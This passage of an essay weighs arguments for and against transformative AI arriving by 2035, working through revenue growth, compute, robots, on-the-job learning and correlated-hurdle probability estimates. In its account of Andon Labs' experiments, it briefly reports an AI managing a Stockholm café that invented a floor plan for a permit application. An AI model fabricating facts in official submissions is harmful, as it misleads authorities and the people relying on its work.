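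It is also hard to see how Bouchard's evidence leads to 0.02%. In a footnote, Bouchard says the point about video is that nobody knows when researchers will solve it, not that they are extremely unlikely to do so within seven years. Bouchard also wouldn't object to people saying they have no idea when AGI will arrive. That attitude supports a wide forecast.

Other critics of scaling are less confident about the delay. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* quotes Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks AI needs different methods, as saying in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a long tail beyond that. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* reports that about three quarters of AI experts think scaling up language models will not lead to AGI. But if there is a one in four chance that the remaining quarter are right, and a 40%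 chance of AGI by 2035 if they are, then the overall chance of AGI by 2035 is at least 10%.

Recent events have weakened this argument. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin reviews the evidence up to July for the 80,000 Hours podcast. In late 2025 many people in the industry thought useful agents would have to wait for continual learning, the ability to keep learning during use, or for some other large advance. In December programmers began handing substantial projects to Claude Opus 4.5. Wiblin knew of no progress on the supposed obstacles, and he attributes the change to more data and compute, which reduced the chance of a mistake at each step.

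Bouchard also argued in November 2025 that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about the unit distance problem in geometry. Wiblin found it hard to say what this implies for AGI, because the model combined existing techniques and OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had tried. Still, a forecast can no longer rely on there being no such case.

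### On-the-job learning and messy work

Patel argued in his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI cannot replace most employees until it can learn on the job. He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt and leave written notes for the next. He also expected plenty of warning before AI could do this well, because companies would release a broken early version first.

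If no such version exists yet, arrival in the next few years is less likely. How much this lowers the chance by 2035 depends on how long the warning lasts. Suppose the overall median stays at 2045 and the yearly chance is constant after the minimum warning period.

| Minimum warning | Earliest arrival | Chance by end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | end of 2029 | 23% |
| 5 years | end of 2031 | 18% |
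| 7 years | end of 2033 | 11% |
| 7.2 years | early 2034 | 10% |

A log-normal forecast with a sigma of 1 needs a delay of only slightly more than five years. Either delay is much longer than people in this debate expect. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a good form of continual learning replaces a clumsy one within the same year. Greenblatt thinks AI will probably automate AI research before it matches the best humans at learning on the job, in which case the warning might never come. He thinks AI learning differs from human learning in degree, since AI is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each attempt but is improving at both.

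The results on messy work are better evidence for a sceptic. Running a business offers little of the automatic checking that has helped AI with coding and mathematics. It involves vague goals, unexpected problems and results that take months to appear. Wiblin reports that AI models turned $500 into about $10,000 in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation of a vending-machine business, up from $1,000 a year earlier. The benchmark's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000.

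Andon Labs also put AI in charge of two real businesses. Its Stockholm café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them. The balance of its San Francisco shop fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, largely because of rent. Most new cafés fail under human managers too, so the losses matter less than the AI's lack of attention to long-term strategy. On AA-Briefcase, a test that simulates a month of office work, the best model fully completed a task only about 3% of the time.

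In the conversation with Barnett, Erdil gave a theoretical reason to expect such a gap. He argued that a task is probably hard for AI if nearly all humans do it about equally well, because evolution has probably optimised people for it. Chess ability, by contrast, varies widely among humans, which suggests that evolution never optimised them for it. Computers needed about 100,000 times as much compute and software progress to go from an average club player to a world champion. Common sense and the ability to adapt a plan would then be among the last things to automate, although they look ordinary.

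METR's task horizons do little to settle whether the chance is below ten percent, because they mostly cover well-specified software work. Some of the usual cautions about them only push the forecast date back. A person who already knows the code might finish a task in a tenth of the time METR assumes, but correcting for that adds only 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the recent pace of one every four months. A more serious caution is METR's rule of thumb that, at the length where AI succeeds half the time, it always completes a third of the tasks and never completes another third, however often it tries.

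Nobody has a good measure of whether the gap between messy and clean tasks is growing. If training on code and mathematics carries over only weakly to other work, a forecaster might reasonably put the chance of transformative AI by 2035 at 7%. Someone who is 60% sure that the carry-over is weak, and would otherwise say 28%, gets 15%. They would have to be 86% sure to get below 10%, but Wiblin could find almost no public evidence on how large the carry-over is.

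### AI research without a lasting speed-up

Many forecasts with early dates assume that AI will speed up its own development. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on this. Wiblin reports that Claude writes 80% of the company's merged code and that each employee ships eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. In selected cases where researchers had gone in the wrong direction, the model suggested a better one 64% of the time, as judged by AI. It did so only 20% of the time where the researchers thought they had chosen well.

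None of this has yet produced a clear, sustained acceleration. Claude Mythos Preview made about six months of progress in three months on Anthropic's internal index, but the rate seemed to return to its previous level over the next two months. Wiblin suspects that the jump came from training an unusually large model. Estimates of how much AI speeds up individual programmers also vary widely. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average speed-up of four times, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its figure was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

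A shortage of computing power for experiments could explain why more code has not led to faster progress. One researcher told Wiblin that work that took a year during a PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon, yet the field had needed gains like that just to keep progress steady.

These observations favour a slower forecast, but they don't by themselves justify a very small chance of early arrival. Erdil gave about a 10% chance to a tenfold burst of algorithmic progress without much more compute, and a 30% chance that AI would automate remote work within ten years. Even if every such burst led to full automation in time, at least 20 of those 30 points would come from scenarios without a burst. Ruling out the burst would therefore still leave a chance of at least 20/90, or about 22%.

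Erdil's numbers also show that a person can be confident in arguments they do not consider strong. He gave a burst about a 50% chance if his objections to it failed, so his 10% total implies that he was roughly 80% sure that the objections held.

### Chips, power and robots

Physical industry cannot grow as fast as software. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working humanoid prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, durable robots, and he doesn't think such a prototype exists. Current robot hands lack the sensitivity and precision of human ones, and a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week has little economic use. In Lee's experience, simpler robots can also take a long time to spread. Sidewalk delivery robots worked well six years ago and seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still haven't.

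Cotra answers that the main problem with today's robots is their software. She believes manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year. If they made 10,000 in the coming year and doubled production annually, the total would reach one million in under seven years and 100 million in just over 13. To reach 100 million by the end of 2035, production would have to triple every year. The time needed to build robots therefore rules out arrival by 2035 only if the milestone requires about as many robots as a large country has people. Cotra suggests a few million would be enough, and annual doubling would produce that many by about 2034.

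Lee adds that much industrial knowledge exists only in workers' heads. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this kind of work because chip production is so profitable. Neither has measured how many people the industry depends on, though Cotra would like somebody to find out.

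Chip supply also affects purely digital milestones. According to Wiblin, the compute available for AI is tripling every year, while the number of machines that print chips grows by only 20%. AI companies have made up much of the difference by taking chips that would have gone into phones, computers and games, but by about 2030 few will be left to take. This is a good reason to expect slower progress in the 2030s. However, if a forecaster keeps a 2045 median, expecting this slowdown raises their estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2035, as in the compute-based example.

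### Compute for an AI workforce

Erdil's comparison of chips with brains is about the computing power needed to run trained AI workers. He estimates that NVIDIA's data-centre chips could perform 4 × 10^21 operations per second at the end of 2024, compared with 10^25 for all human brains.

If compute triples every year, it reaches 10^25 operations per second in early 2032. If it triples until the end of 2030 and then grows by 30% a year, it gets there in autumn 2035. The obstacle is money. Tripling from 2024 gives 3.6 × 10^22 operations per second at the end of 2026, and reaching 10^25 by the end of 2035 would take 280 times as much. Even if the price of compute fell by 30% a year, annual spending would have to rise elevenfold, from about $600 billion to nearly $7 trillion, or around a twentieth of current world output. A sceptic can reasonably doubt that this will happen by 2035.

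But the computation done by all human brains may be the wrong standard for remote work. If the people who do that work make up a tenth of humanity, the requirement falls to 10^24, and annual spending would have to grow by only about 12%. To justify a chance below ten percent by 2035 on this ground, a forecaster would have to be nearly certain of the higher requirement, and Erdil himself wrote that it was unclear whether AI would use computation more or less efficiently than brains.

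In 2025 Erdil also expected AI to become more expensive, relative to humans, as its tasks grew longer. Wiblin had a similar worry until he saw an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood found that on METR's tasks, AI's cost had stayed at about 3% of the human cost as the tasks got longer. The analysis covers one benchmark of fairly clean tasks, so Erdil may still be right about messy ones.

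Erdil noted that AI revenue per chip had not grown since ChatGPT appeared, and he thought it might fall by 2030. But in the first half of 2026, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an eightfold annual rate. If their compute grew only threefold a year, as the world's did, their revenue per unit of compute rose by about 60% in six months. The rent for an H100, an NVIDIA chip from 2022, has also risen by half since December.

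### Slowing revenue growth

Erdil wrote in April 2025 that he would be surprised if AI revenue kept doubling at least once a year for eight years. So far it has grown much faster. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May 2026, and Wiblin reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were together on track for more than $200 billion by the end of the year.

Erdil's threshold for the automation of remote work was $20 trillion of annual revenue for NVIDIA. If the same threshold is applied to the two AI companies, their revenue has to grow a hundredfold from $200 billion, which is 6.6 doublings. The next table shows how long that takes if the growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling, as Erdil expected, and how quickly growth would have to slow for them to reach the threshold only after 2035.

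| First doubling takes | Time to $20 trillion with a 30% slowdown | Slowdown per doubling needed to miss 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (pace of early 2026) | 7.6 years | over 33% |
| 6 months | 11.5 years | over 26% |
| 12 months | 23 years | over 10% |

With a 30% slowdown per doubling, the pace of early 2026 leads to $20 trillion in 2034. That result is unreliable because it starts from an extraordinary half-year, and short bursts of growth tend not to last. Without any slowdown, Anthropic's revenue alone would equal current world output in early 2028. Growth could also slow abruptly, as it did for internet companies after 2000.

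To get below 10% on revenue grounds, a forecaster has to be more than 90% sure both that growth will slow beyond the limit in the last column and that remote work can't be automated at lower revenue. In 2025 that was defensible for someone who expected annual doubling to end soon. The evidence has now weakened the revenue argument more than any of the others, and Erdil had already named revenue as the most informative thing he got wrong in his 2023 forecast.

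### Slow adoption

A person can expect very capable AI soon and still expect the economy to change slowly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats disagreement about economic change as separate from disagreement about the technology. Factories take time to build, companies have to reorganise, and workers or regulators may resist. Some economic sceptics expect the transformation in the 2040s or later, whatever they think about the technical timeline.

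*Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical paper, describes a related argument by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues. Slow innovation in one sector holds back every sector that depends on it, even those advancing quickly. Research has also become less productive in many fields, which makes the bottleneck more expensive to remove. Automating mathematics or coding might then raise growth only a little.

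For a milestone such as fast economic growth, this kind of delay can easily produce a narrow left tail. If the capability has a 28% chance of arriving by the end of 2035 and its effects take another six years, the chance of seeing those effects by the end of 2035 is 10%, but their median date is 2051. To get the same 10% chance while keeping the median for the effects at 2045, a forecaster needs a delay of more than seven years, as in the calculation for warning signs.

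Adoption doesn't affect whether AI could do all remote work, because that milestone doesn't require anyone to use it. Adoption matters partly for Ord's version of transformative AI, which requires the rate of scientific and technological progress to double. So far, the speed of adoption has varied by industry. Businesses have adopted AI software so quickly that it is perhaps the fastest-growing industry of its size in history, while self-driving taxis are still scaling up a decade after their software could handle 99% of cases.

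### Several grounds together

No single argument would make most forecasters confident enough to go below ten percent, but several together might. Suppose two arguments each have a 50% chance of being right, and either one alone would reduce the chance of transformative AI by 2035 from 28% to 3%. If the arguments are independent, there is a 25% chance that both are wrong, and the overall chance of transformative AI by 2035 is about 9%. With three such arguments, it is about 6%. This is probably the best case for a forecast below ten percent, since it does not require great certainty about any one argument.

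However, it is doubtful that the arguments are independent. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI keeps improving quickly and overcomes every obstacle, which would make all the arguments wrong. Otherwise, each argument has a 71% chance of being right, so its overall chance is still about even. Two arguments then lower the chance of transformative AI by 2035 to 12%, and three lower it to 11%. More arguments would hardly lower it further, because they would all still be wrong in the 30% case.

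The same issue arises with the forecast by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. They multiplied the chances of clearing ten hurdles, five of which were technical:

- 60% for suitable algorithms
- 40% for training that is fast enough
- 16% for a low enough running cost
- 60% for cheap, capable robots
- 46% for enough chips and power

Together these give 1.1%. The estimated chance of avoiding wars, regulation, pandemics and other disruptions is about 38%, which lowers the total to 0.4%. If the milestone needed no robots, and running costs and chip supply were no obstacle, the remaining figures for algorithms and training would give 24% by 2043. Only the possible disruptions would bring that below 10%, to 9%.

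Critics objected that these hurdles are related. Consider five hurdles that each have a 50% chance of being cleared. If they are independent, the chance of clearing all five is 3%. But suppose there is a 30% chance of a fast world, in which each hurdle has a 95% chance, and a 70% chance of a slow one, in which each has a 31% chance. Each hurdle still has a 50% chance overall, yet the chance of clearing all five is 23%. Once four have been cleared, the fifth has a 93% chance, because the world is then almost certainly the fast one.

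Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they already made each probability conditional on success at the previous steps. If so, their calculation is valid and the dispute is about the inputs. They would have to defend their estimates of 60% for robots and 46% for chips and power in a world that already has cheap AI able to learn nearly any human task, and could use that AI to design all three.

### Who has to prove what

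Bouchard thinks that there is "no particular reason" to expect the missing knowledge soon, and that people who forecast early AGI should therefore show how it will happen. In *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%*, a 2026 discussion thread, a commenter who gives AGI less than a 0.01% chance by the end of 2035 similarly objects that many inputs to the *AI 2027* model were its creators' guesses. The person who started the thread relied instead on a combination of public forecasts, which gave about 10% for 2026 alone. Another participant answered that the questions behind those forecasts mostly test narrow skills, and that a company could train a single model to pass them without coming close to general intelligence.

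These are fair criticisms of particular forecasts with early dates, but they don't justify a probability near zero. If the *AI 2027* model is worthless, a forecaster should go back to the probability they would give without it, which could be 2% or 28%. A 0.01% forecast is a strong claim, since it implies that only about one in 10,000 worlds with the same evidence as ours would produce AGI by 2035.

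Someone who knows little about AI can reasonably start with a low figure, and the burden of proof is then on whoever argues for a higher one. Before he studied the subject, Erdil might have given a median of 200 years until economic growth reaches 30% a year. At a constant hazard rate, that implies about a 3% chance within nine years. To raise that to 10%, he would need evidence 3.6 times as likely if such growth comes within those nine years as if it doesn't.

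Hanson's history of AI demonstrations suggests they provide no such evidence. If impressive demonstrations appear every decade whether or not AGI is close, another one should not change a forecast. But his argument is weaker against revenue in the tens of billions of dollars, or against agents that complete a day of professional programming, because earlier waves of AI produced nothing comparable.

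Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works for the US government, wrote in a personal capacity in March 2026 that "we no longer have strong quantitative indicators that transformative AI isn't coming soon". Wiblin agrees with him. A few years ago, a sceptic could point to a measured gap between AI and human performance and estimate how long it would take to close. On many tests, that gap has now closed. Sceptics have therefore lost the most straightforward way to show that transformative AI is far off, though this does not prove that it is near.

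A forecaster with a median in 2045 has already accepted that a path to transformative AI probably exists and takes about two decades, so they can't justify a low chance by 2035 by saying that nobody has shown them a path, as someone with a median in 2150 still could. To put only 5% on the first nine years, they have to know something about the order of events along that path, such as a necessary step that cannot finish before 2034, and be as confident in it as the percentages calculated above require.
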